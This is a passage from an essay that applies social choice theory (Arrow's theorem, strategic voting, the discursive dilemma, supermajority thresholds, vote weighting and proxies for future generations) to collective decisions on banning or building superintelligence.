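Putting only two options on the ballot avoids Arrow's theorem, but somebody has to choose which two. In the example, 67% would vote for building over a conditional ban, but 65% would vote for a permanent ban over building.

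### Strategic voting and the power to set the agenda

In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that use people's rankings, without chance, to pick one winner. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one person always gets her way or somebody can sometimes get a result she prefers by misstating her ranking.

In the example, if everyone votes for their favourite option, building wins, which is the worst outcome for the cautious voters. If slightly more than 3% of the electorate switched from the conditional ban to the permanent ban, the permanent ban would win and the cautious voters would get their second choice.

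The theorem doesn't show that people will vote this way, or that they will know enough about one another's plans to do it well. Hardly anyone could change the result of a worldwide ballot alone, though a government casting a large bloc of votes in an international assembly might be able to. If people did vote this way, the vote would still produce a winner, but the tally would be a poorer guide to what people wanted.

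Real proposals for superintelligence also differ in several ways at once, such as how strict a ban is, how long it lasts, who controls the technology and who benefits. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that majority cycles over such proposals will generally include almost every possible policy, so a series of majority votes can lead from nearly any policy to nearly any other. McKelvey assumed only that preferences vary smoothly and that no two people's preferences match, even over a small range. Someone who controls the order of proposals could therefore steer voters to a policy that all of them like less than the one they started with.

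Suppose three equal blocs, Red, Green and Blue, vote on how to divide the benefits of a superintelligence, and each cares only about its own share. They start with 33 units each. Red and Green vote for 40 units each and nothing for Blue. Red and Blue then vote for 45 for Red, 5 for Blue and nothing for Green. Green and Blue then vote for 10 each and nothing for Red. Every proposal passes two to one, but all three blocs end up far below 33.

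This only works if voters accept each gain without looking ahead and nobody but the chair can make proposals. The chair must also end the meeting before somebody suggests going back to 33 units each, which would pass unanimously. Later theorists found that, under more plausible agendas, votes tend to end near the centre of opinion. McKelvey's theorem is a good reason not to let one government or company set the agenda, but it doesn't show that a fairly run vote would end somewhere arbitrary.

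### Putting the options on one scale

Arrow required a rule to work for any set of rankings. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black had shown that majority voting works if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same ordering of options. This means that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. If the number of voters is odd, there can be no cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter has as many people on her permissive side as on her restrictive side, so if someone proposes a stricter policy than her favourite, she and everyone on her permissive side form a majority against it. The same reasoning applies to a more permissive proposal.

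The prohibitionists' preferences aren't single-peaked when the options are ordered from building now to a permanent ban, because they rank the conditional ban, in the middle, below both ends. Reordering the three options doesn't help, as Morreau (2014) invites readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Each option is some bloc's last choice, so some bloc will always rank the middle option last, which a single-peaked voter can't do.

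If the prohibitionists ranked the conditional ban second, it would beat building by 65% to 35% and the permanent ban by 68% to 32%. It would still beat both if only slightly more than half of them changed their minds.

In the Future of Life Institute's American poll, supporters of a permanent ban were a minority, but they and supporters of a conditional ban together formed a majority. This suggests that if people's preferences were single-peaked, the median American would support a conditional ban, which could then defeat the alternatives. But the pollsters didn't ask for full rankings, so nobody knows how many respondents would rank the options as the prohibitionists do. Deliberation might reduce that number, since it made rankings more nearly single-peaked in the deliberative polls described earlier.

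### Using how strongly people feel

Another way around Arrow's result is to use more information than he allowed. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda recommended giving points for each place in a voter's ranking. Suppose a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. For every 100 voters in the example, building gets 102 points, the conditional ban 101 and the permanent ban 97.

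The result is clear, but a small change in votes could reverse it. If one builder in every 100 voters became a cautious voter, the conditional ban would win by 102 points to 100, although 66% of voters would still prefer building to it. If the 34 cautious voters then came to prefer building to a permanent ban, building would win by 134 to 102, even though nobody had changed their mind about building versus a conditional ban. Arrow's last condition forbids such a reversal. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that an option on the ballot is hardly irrelevant, and where people rank the permanent ban may give some clue to how strongly they feel about the other options.

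Borda's rule is also easy to manipulate, since voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last. When told this, Borda reportedly said he meant his scheme for honest people.

In approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable. If only the builders also approve of their second choice, the conditional ban wins with 68%. If only the cautious voters do so, the permanent ban wins with 65%, and if only the prohibitionists do, building wins with 67%. Approval voting breaks the cycle, but the rankings are the same in all three cases, so the winner depends on which bloc finds its second choice acceptable.

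Grades provide more detail than rankings. Suppose the builders call building good, a conditional ban acceptable and a permanent ban terrible. The other two blocs call their first choice good, their second poor and their last terrible. The conditional ban then has a median grade of "acceptable", while the other two options have "poor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, with an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions when those conditions are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem didn't cover this kind of voting.

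Grading works well only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. One person might call a permanent ban terrible because her shares would fall, and another might call building superintelligence terrible because she expects it to kill her children. Translating the ballot into hundreds of languages would make a common standard even harder to achieve.

The economist Amartya Sen found in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels does not escape Arrow's result unless the rule also compares one person's gains with another's. Sen argued that rough comparisons are often possible. Few people would deny, for example, that one person's death is a greater loss than a month's delay in another's profits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes his view of the field as "possibilist".

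Comparing welfare is much harder between people with different moral views. Ruth and David, for example, disagree about a launch because only David counts people not yet born. Adding up the years that living people stand to gain would favour Ruth's view, and including the lives of future people would favour David's. So comparing welfare could settle many conflicts of interest over superintelligence, but somebody would have to decide whose welfare counts before it could settle this disagreement.

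### How often cycles occur

If every combination of rankings were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. Political elections seem to produce cycles much less often. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked whether ranked elections had a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head. No such candidate existed in 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and 0 of 328 Australian elections, which is less than 1% overall.

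Smaller and more unusual votes more often fail to produce a clear winner. About 26% of 22,309 online polls, most with few voters and many options, had no option that beat every other. Some of these failures were probably ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that 86% of a varied collection, which included motor races and rankings of cities, had an option that beat every other, and another 8% had one that beat or tied with every other.

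One of the American cycles occurred in a 2021 race for a Minneapolis council seat, with roughly 10,000 voters. Cam Gordon would have beaten Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah would have beaten Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 225. Worlobah won the seat because the city eliminates the weakest candidates in turn. The other cycle, in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, included a contest with a margin of 46 votes. Both cycles included narrow margins, whereas every majority in the superintelligence example is about two-thirds.

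Ordinary voting rules can also reject an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten either of his two rivals one-on-one, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes. A conditional ban could lose in the same way if many people ranked it second but few ranked it first.

These elections are encouraging, but voters were choosing officeholders, often from candidates who stood somewhere between left and right. Policies on superintelligence vary along more dimensions, so votes on them may produce cycles more often.

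### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

A group can contradict itself even on the simple question of whether to build superintelligence. Suppose everyone agrees that humanity should build it if, and only if, it can be made safe and its benefits would be fairly shared. Suppose also that 20% of voters believe both conditions hold, 35% believe only that it can be made safe, 35% believe only that the benefits would be fairly shared, and 10% believe neither. Then 55% think it can be made safe and 55% think the benefits would be fairly shared, but 80% oppose building it.

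Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. A majority might find that a contract existed, and a majority might find that the defendant's conduct would break such a contract, yet only a minority might find both and so hold the defendant liable.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods for turning people's yes-or-no judgements on connected questions into group answers. No method can guarantee that these answers will be both complete and consistent while meeting three conditions. It must accept any combination of individually consistent judgements, give everyone equal weight, and treat every question alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on its members' answers to that question.

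Groups can avoid contradictions by giving up one of these demands. They could give up equality and let a single authority decide. They could also accept an answer only when more than two-thirds support it, which prevents contradictions among three connected questions. In the example, the group would then reject building superintelligence but leave open both whether it was safe and whether its benefits were fair. List and Pettit warn that a group that could decide only when its members largely agreed would usually be in "a state of suspended animation".

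The more practical choice is between conclusion-based and premise-based procedures. In the first, people vote only on whether to build, without giving their reasons. In the second, they vote on safety and on fairness, and the group follows whatever those answers imply. In the example, the conclusion-based procedure keeps the ban, while the premise-based procedure lifts it against the wishes of 80% of voters. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't determine which to use.

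The two procedures could often give different results. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* shows that this becomes nearly certain in a large group if people judge two conditions independently and each condition has between 50% and 71% support. If 60% think superintelligence can be made safe and 60% think its benefits would be fair, only 36% will believe both. With four conditions, even 80% support for each would mean that only 41% accept them all. In practice the dilemma is less likely because the judgements would not be independent. Someone who trusts the developers about safety will probably also trust them about sharing the benefits.

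A conditional ban could be lifted against the majority's judgment if separate bodies certify each condition. Safety experts might approve the technology and economists might approve the plan for sharing its benefits, even though most people think at least one of those approvals is wrong. The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this problem by requiring strong public buy-in, which makes the public's view of the overall decision one of the conditions.

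Voting on premises has an advantage when the premises are matters of fact. Suppose superintelligence would be safe and its benefits would be fairly shared, and each voter has an independent 60% chance of judging each point correctly. In a large electorate, a majority vote on each premise will almost certainly give the right answer. But only 36% of voters will judge both premises correctly and support building, so a vote on the conclusion would keep a ban that ought to end. If either premise were false, both procedures would keep the ban. Some people will prefer to vote on the conclusion because that errs towards caution, and a ban can be lifted later but a launch may be irreversible. The advantage of voting on premises also shrinks if voters all rely on the same mistaken experts, and it's unclear what a correct answer about fairness would be.

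Premise-based voting also gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs about safety. In the example, 35% think superintelligence can be made safe but oppose building it because the benefits would be unfairly shared. If one in six of them voted "unsafe", the safety premise would fail. The group would then reach the conclusion most of its members wanted, but its recorded judgement on safety would not match what they believed.

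People would have to choose a procedure before they knew how opinion was divided. If they waited, the 20% who wanted to build would ask for votes on the premises, and the other 80% would ask for a vote on the conclusion. The 80% would then win a majority vote on which procedure to use, and the ban would stay in place.

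## Voting thresholds and whose votes count

Majority cycles can't arise if the only question is whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. People can still disagree about how large a majority should be required to lift the ban and whose votes should count.

### The case for a simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

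- It always gives a result, which may be a tie.
- It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
- It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote.
- It responds to changes of mind, so one person switching sides is enough to break a tie.

Requiring a two-thirds vote to lift a ban breaks the third condition, that the rule treat both options alike, because the ban stays whether 60% vote to lift it or to keep it. Requiring two-thirds for either option would treat them alike but break the fourth condition, because a 60–40 vote would choose neither and one more vote wouldn't change that. The default would then apply. May's theorem shows that every supermajority rule for lifting a ban favours one option, but not that favouring one is wrong.

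Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, gave a different argument for simple majority. He imagined someone choosing a voting rule before she knows what proposals will come up. She wants to minimize how often a policy she opposes passes or one she supports fails. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the single best rule for her. In a committee of five whose members are each equally likely to vote either way, she gets the result she wants 69% of the time if a proposal needs three votes, 62.5% if it needs four, and 53% if it needs all five.

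Rae treats the two kinds of disappointment as equally bad. Suppose instead that an unwanted launch is c times as bad for a person as an unwanted ban. If a share p of voters want to launch, lifting the ban does less total harm than keeping it when p > c(1 − p), or

p > c / (1 + c)

The right threshold is then a half if c is 1, two-thirds if c is 2, and 90% if c is 9.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

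The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a threshold as a trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they describe two costs that a person expects from any rule. One is the harm that others' decisions will do her, which falls as more people have to agree and reaches zero at unanimity, since she can then block anything. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people have to agree and rises very steeply near unanimity. She should choose the threshold with the lowest total. With made-up figures, the costs might look like this:

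| Share that must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 90% | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A two-thirds threshold is best here. If being outvoted were ten times as harmful, the best threshold would be 90%, and at a hundred times it would be unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion about decisions that could severely harm a person, such as taking away her property. She may accept only a rule close to unanimity, and otherwise prefer no collective decision at all.

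At the other extreme is a rule that lets any one member act for the whole group. Their example is a town where anybody can order repairs to their own street and the taxpayers share the bill. Much the same rule currently applies to superintelligence, because any company able to build it may do so, and everyone shares the risk. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, points out that dictatorship would be the best rule if the effort of reaching agreement were all that mattered.

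*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) shows that the model assumes a particular shape for the total-cost curve. With other shapes, the best choice may be unanimity or leaving the matter to individuals, and several majorities may be equally good.

### Whether irreversibility justifies a higher threshold

Since people can lift a ban but perhaps never undo a launch, it seems reasonable to set c well above 1, which puts the threshold for lifting the ban above one half. Thresholds in real votes on hard-to-reverse decisions have varied. The independence referendums in Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014 required a simple majority, while Montenegro's in 2006 required 55% and passed with 55.5%.

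One reply is that delay also does harm, since about 310 million people would die during a five-year ban at the current rate, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. Buchanan and Tullock likewise count the value of agreements that people never reach as part of the burden of reaching agreement. If the figures in both columns of the table are a hundred times as large, a two-thirds threshold is best again.

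A better reply is that the argument weakens as the threshold rises. A high threshold for lifting a ban is supposed to be acceptable because a ban is reversible, but raising the threshold makes the ban harder to reverse. If lifting it took unanimity, one refusal could make it permanent. The irreversibility of a launch therefore supports a threshold somewhat above half, but gives less support to one near unanimity. Someone who thinks a launch could end humanity can answer that even a ban that is very hard to lift is better than a launch that nobody can undo. She is right, but her answer relies on how bad extinction would be, and her opponents dispute either its likelihood or how much future generations count.

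A supermajority rule may also change how people vote. Messner (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, models voters who can carry out an irreversible project now or postpone the decision until they know more about what they want. The best rule in the model is a supermajority, but it can make voters less cautious, and the group may go ahead at once with a project it would have postponed under simple majority. This is possibly because supporters who wait may never again find enough votes. If 67% favoured a launch this year, some of them might vote for it despite their doubts because they expected to fall short next year.

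### The arithmetic of unanimity

The United Nations has 193 member states. Suppose that lifting a ban needs all of them to consent, and that each does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that they all consent is 0.95 to the power 193, or about 1 in 20,000. For a 50% chance, each state would have to consent with probability 0.996. If the probability stays at 0.95 but up to 19 states can refuse, which is roughly a 90% threshold, the chance of success rises above 99%.

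Unanimity is much easier to reach with only five veto holders. If each consents independently with probability 0.8, all five consent 33% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that states decide independently. Suppose the evidence for safety has an even chance of being good or poor, and each state consents with probability 0.999 if it is good and 0.901 if it is poor. Each state's average probability of consent is still 0.95, but all 193 now consent about 41% of the time, because good evidence persuades nearly all of them at once. Conflicting interests make unanimity less likely. Suppose each of the five states with vetoes refuses a fifth of the time. If they always decided alike, they would lift the ban 80% of the time. If no two ever refused together, one of them would refuse at every vote and the ban would never end.

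Bargaining can help, because states that would gain from a launch can offer something to those that object. But it also gives states a reason to refuse a proposal they like. Suppose lifting the ban is worth 10 units to each of 193 states, or 1,930 in total. If every state demands 11 units for its consent, the demands come to 2,123 and there is no deal. Under a two-thirds rule, the others can leave out a state that asks for too much. Buchanan and Tullock expected that under unanimity the rewards would go to the most stubborn and apparently unreasonable bargainers, and that large groups would hardly ever agree.

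A state may have good reasons to want a veto. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock consider the owner of an oil well with better equipment than most of his neighbours. He may want the group to limit drilling but fear that a majority would set his quota. Similarly, a country with the most advanced AI laboratories could support a ban but fear that a majority would set its terms.

### States, people and square roots

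According to recent UN population estimates, just over half of humanity lives in seven countries: India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Suppose that 55% of people in each of those countries want to lift the ban, and 40% in every other country. If each person had one vote, 48% would vote to lift the ban, so it would stay under simple majority rule. If each government instead had votes in proportion to its population and cast them all the way its majority wanted, 51% of votes would be for lifting the ban, and it would end. If each state had one vote, the ban would stay by 186 votes to 7.

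A two-thirds threshold makes it even more important how votes are weighted. With one vote per state, the 65 least populous members, home to about 1% of humanity, could keep the ban in place. With votes in proportion to population, India and China together could do so.

Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise for the UN General Assembly in 1946. *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems* (Maaser and Napel, 2007) states that, under his rule, a constituency's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. Penrose wanted every person to have the same chance of indirectly deciding the outcome. If people vote as if tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote settles a national ballot of N voters is about 0.8/√N. That is 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country with 100 million. The larger country therefore needs only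 ten times the power in the assembly to give its citizens an equal say, even though it has a hundred times as many voters.

Citizens of one country usually share news and leaders, so their votes are not independent. The more alike they vote, the stronger the case for basing a country's voting weight more on its population than on the square root of its population. Maaser and Napel acknowledge that Penrose's original argument holds only under very specific conditions, but in their simulations of a different kind of decision, the square-root rule still came close to equal representation.

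A state's share of the votes is not the same as its power. A member with 51% of the votes has all the power under simple majority, and under unanimity every member is equally powerful whatever its share. Machover (2007), in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, gives the threshold at which votes and power match most closely, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the members' shares of the votes:

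q = ½ (1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + …))

This threshold comes to about 62% for the 27 EU members he considered and about 55% for the UN's 193. He notes that any threshold from 55% to 69% works nearly as well in the EU, so states could agree on the weights first and argue about the threshold separately.

### Weights by risk, knowledge and power

Some philosophers, including Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, argue that people should have power in proportion to what they have at stake. If votes were proportional to the years of life people might lose from a launch, someone with 60 years left would get twelve times as many votes as someone with 5. But the older person may have more to lose from a delay, which would be a reason to give her more votes. The people with the most at stake may be those not yet born, who can't vote.

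John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people in 1861. Later theorists showed that on factual questions, if voters judge independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An expert who is right 90% of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, so six of the less accurate voters could outvote the expert. Experts who share the same training and assumptions should count for less than the formula suggests, because their errors are not independent. Their knowledge may justify more say over whether a system is safe, but it gives them no special claim to decide how much risk other people should run. Many also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the companies that want to build superintelligence.

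Votes could also be allocated by power, since a ban will not last unless those able to break it agree to it. One measure of power is computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The table compares each country's share of the votes under this scheme and the others.

| Votes in proportion to | United States | China | Seven most populous states |
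|---|---|---|---|
| Statehood (one each) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Square root of population | 2% | 5% | 19% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 51% |
| Computing capacity | 72% | about 10% | about 82% or more |

If votes were based on computing capacity, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. If votes went to the owners of the chips instead of the countries that host them, five companies could meet it together. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up about a third of China's total. Every party would have a reason to dispute the count and to buy more chips before the vote.

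Giving the most votes to those best able to build superintelligence would let them decide when to lift the ban on themselves. Countries without the chips would have almost no say. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article by Nicolas Miailhe in The Korea Times, suggests that such "middle powers" pool their computing budgets and expertise to gain leverage. That might help them in negotiations, but it would not by itself give their citizens an equal vote.

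### Who chooses the rule

People who disagree about building superintelligence will probably also disagree about the voting rule. Supporters of a ban will want a high threshold for lifting it, and developers will want a low one. If they vote on the threshold, they first need a threshold for that vote, and so on without end.

European governments have had this kind of dispute. In 2007 Poland pressed for square-root voting in the EU's Council of Ministers and was left almost alone. The four largest members insisted on a threshold that would let the four of them together block a decision. Machover observes that governments care considerably more about the power to block decisions than about the power to pass them.

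In 2004 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson called a voting rule "self-stable" if no alternative wins when people use the rule to decide whether to replace it. Suppose 100 voters are choosing between a simple majority and two-thirds as the lifting threshold, and 60 of them prefer a simple majority. If the current rule is a simple majority, it survives because only 40 voters want to change it. If the current rule is two-thirds, it also survives because changing it takes 67 votes. Both rules are self-stable, so the group keeps whichever it started with. If 70 voters preferred a simple majority, they would have enough votes to replace the two-thirds rule.

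Barberà and Jackson also considered constitutions that have one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. A self-stable pair always exists. For example, if a group adopts the rule that one member likes best and requires unanimity to change it, that member will block any change. So the regress need not make a rule unstable once people have adopted it. But a stable rule can still be unfair, and the group still needs a way to choose its first rule.

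People sometimes establish a new rule by accepting it, whatever the old rule required. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, could be amended only if all thirteen states agreed. The framers of the present Constitution declared that nine states would be enough to bring it into force among those nine, and the other four eventually joined. Countries that agreed on a way to lift a ban on superintelligence might adopt it in the same way, but they could not limit the effects of a launch to the countries that had joined.

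Agreement on a rule might be easier if people didn't know which side it would favour. Rae, like Buchanan and Tullock, gets his results by imagining someone who chooses a rule for many future decisions without knowing which votes she will lose. With superintelligence there may be only one decision that matters, and many people already know how they would vote. They would be less sure if they chose the rule now for a vote in twenty years. By then the evidence might have changed, and a country that now expects to lead in AI might have fallen behind. That uncertainty would give each side some reason to agree to a rule it would find tolerable even if it lost.

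Hiding people's age and wealth from them when they choose a voting rule would not remove disagreements about value. Ruth, who counts only people who already exist, might think an unwanted launch half as bad as an unwanted ban, and so set the threshold for lifting a ban at a third. David, who counts all future generations, might think an unwanted launch 99 times as bad and set the threshold at 99%. Both can reach these figures without knowing how old or rich they will be. Hiding their moral views as well would remove the disagreement, but it would also take away their basis for judging how bad each mistake would be. If they choose a rule early, they may settle on something like two-thirds because neither knows how the vote will go, but David would have to accept a threshold he thinks is far too low.

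## Speaking for people not yet born

Whatever threshold people choose, only the living can vote, and most of the people affected by a launch may not have been born yet. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a million years, there would be some 16,000 future people for every person alive today. If each had a thousandth of a vote, they would still outvote the living by sixteen to one. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, also expect later generations to outnumber the present one by thousands or millions to one. They argue that governments neglect those generations partly because elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead.

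Somebody would have to cast these votes on future people's behalf. It is hard to say how, because the result would determine who those people will be.

### An electorate that depends on the result

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The Risky Policy gives people a slightly higher standard of living for two centuries, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. These victims would not have been born under the other policy, which complicates the obvious objection that the Risky Policy harms them. A large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and conceiving even a month later produces a different child. Even the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

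Parfit thinks that after two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the Risky Policy is not worse for them, because without it they would never have lived. This non-identity problem troubles anyone who holds what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition, that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person.

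Parfit rejects that intuition and tests his own view on two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women and prevents a disability in 1,000 children a year. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Only the first makes any particular child better off, yet he is inclined to judge the two programmes equally worthwhile. He concludes that when the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who do live are worse off than the people who might have lived instead.

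A proxy for future people could use this principle to compare two policies that lead to populations of the same size. It doesn't help her weigh the risk of extinction, because launching a superintelligence could lead to no people at all or to trillions. Parfit found choices between populations of different sizes much more puzzling, and he did not try to resolve them in that essay.

He also remarks in a note that representation, like promising and friendship, holds only between particular people, so his conclusions do not cover it. A member of parliament mostly acts for constituents who will exist however she votes, whereas a proxy for the unborn has no such constituents. Suppose a launch now would lead to one population in 2300 and a fifty-year ban to an entirely different one. If pollsters could reach both, the first might be glad of the launch and the second glad of the ban, since each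 owes its existence to the choice people made. If the launch killed everybody, there would be no one to poll. The polls need not be unanimous, because people can regret events they owe their lives to, such as a war that brought their parents together. Even so, a proxy can't choose between the options by imagining future people's gratitude. She can only try to look after whoever comes to exist, which is closer to a trustee's job than a representative's.

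### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Their supposed interests can also be used to argue for either side. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people could live as minds running on computers, his estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

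These numbers seem to support moving quickly, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years. If a billion years are at stake, one percentage point of extra risk does as much harm on average as ten million years of delay, so a fifty-year ban would be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one in twenty million. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who borrow his title now often mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

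A permanent ban, by contrast, could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, even if everyone survives. If people could settle the stars only with the help of superintelligence, a ban that never ended would be nearly as bad on his view as a launch that killed everyone. Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a ban has a 5% chance of never ending. The ban is then worth having only if it lowers the risk of the eventual launch to below about 5.3%.

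Bostrom's conclusion requires that value adds up across people and isn't heavily discounted over time, and that creating worthwhile lives is good, but it doesn't require utilitarianism. Parfit leaves open whether causing someone to exist can benefit them. If it can't, people who never live lose nothing by extinction, and a proxy has nobody to defend against it. In the same paper, Bostrom argues that a utilitarian concerned mainly with existing people should put more weight on speed, a perspective he returned to in his 2026 model. Ruth and David disagree about whether future people count, so they would give a proxy different instructions, and choosing the instructions would reopen the disagreement the proxy was supposed to help settle.

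### Commissioners and their powers

Most existing proxies can only advise. In Wales, a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations. The body must publish a reply and explain why it has rejected any of them. The best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government dropped a £1.4 billion motorway scheme near Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road was incompatible with the 2015 law, and the first minister confirmed that the law had been instrumental in the decision. But *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) quotes somebody close to the office who says the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

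Israel created a stronger commissioner in 2001, and Hungary did so in 2008. They could take legal action and use a suspensive veto, which delays a decision but doesn't cancel it. Critics found both offices intrusive, and neither lasted more than about five years in that form. Hungary now has a deputy commissioner within its human rights institution. Averchenkova and colleagues also cite a survey in six countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, in which more than 75% supported institutions for future generations. That support might shrink once such an institution blocked something people wanted.

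People not yet born can't tell a commissioner that she has misjudged what they would want, or vote her out as voters can an ordinary representative. Only the living can dismiss her, and she is supposed to correct their short-sightedness. Some scholars want to back such offices with panels of randomly chosen citizens, which would make a commissioner more answerable to the living but no more so to the unborn.

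### Seats, parents' votes and role play

John and MacAskill would eventually like one chamber of parliament to represent future people. New laws would need the consent of both this upper house and a lower house representing people alive today. The upper house's members would be chosen by lottery, perhaps including some experts. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. The members serving at that time might make that judgment, knowing that their own successors would judge them in turn.

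This ingenious substitute for an election might work for roads or public debt, but it works badly for superintelligence. Members could lose their pensions over a terrible review, and they would lose no more than that for approving a launch that kills everyone. If a reckless launch goes well, the people reviewing it will have survived and benefited from it, so they may judge it too kindly. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative. For now they suggest a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people, each serving for about two years, to advise on behalf of future generations.

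They mention extra votes for parents only as an idea that needs more research. Under this scheme, called Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny, parents vote on behalf of their children. Under-18s are about 30% of the world's population, so parents would cast about 30% of the votes in a worldwide ballot on their children's behalf. Parents are easier to correct than the other proxies, since children can complain and will take over their own votes when they grow up. But children can do this only because they already exist. The scheme does nothing for anyone born after the vote, except so far as parents also care about their later descendants.

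In Japan, a research programme called Future Design asks people to speak as if they lived in the future. Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2017. Groups chose between two sums of money, and taking the larger one left less for the next group. Only 28% of groups took the smaller sum. When one member was assigned to speak for later groups, 60% did. The town of Yahaba tried something similar with real policies in 2015. Some residents planned as if they were living in 2060, then negotiated with residents who spoke for the present. Those speaking for 2060 set different priorities, and many of their proposals survived the negotiation.

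These results suggest that role play can make people more generous towards the future. But in both cases, future people would exist whichever option won, and their needs were fairly clear. Asking someone to speak about superintelligence as a person living in 2300 assumes that humanity survives. She might describe a wonderful world that followed a launch or a contented one that never built anything, but she can't speak for the outcome in which nobody is left, and nobody from 2300 can correct her if she is wrong.

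### The UN Declaration

In September 2024 world leaders promised at a UN summit to safeguard the interests of future generations. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines these as all the generations that do not yet exist "and who will inherit this planet", which presupposes that there will be people to inherit it. The declaration addresses new technology only through a general pledge to spread the benefits and reduce the risks.

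United Nations University describes representing people not yet born as a core task for a proposed UN envoy. In the declaration, governments took note of a proposal by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, without agreeing to create the post, and arranged to review progress in 2028. In March 2025 Guterres said he would appoint an envoy later that year, according to UN Geneva (2025). In June the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post, according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). The UN's official progress tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Guterres leaves office in December 2026, according to CNA's *Guterres enters final UN General Assembly* (2026).

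Governments at the UN agreed that future people matter but would not pay for an envoy to speak for them. SOIF, a group that campaigns for the post, says philanthropists are willing to fund it. Their money would bypass the budget committee, but it would also give the envoy a reason to please her donors. Tilbury finds that less visible work has continued, including plans for a network of UN staff responsible for future generations. She also notes that the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, under a named commissioner.

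### A proxy with a veto

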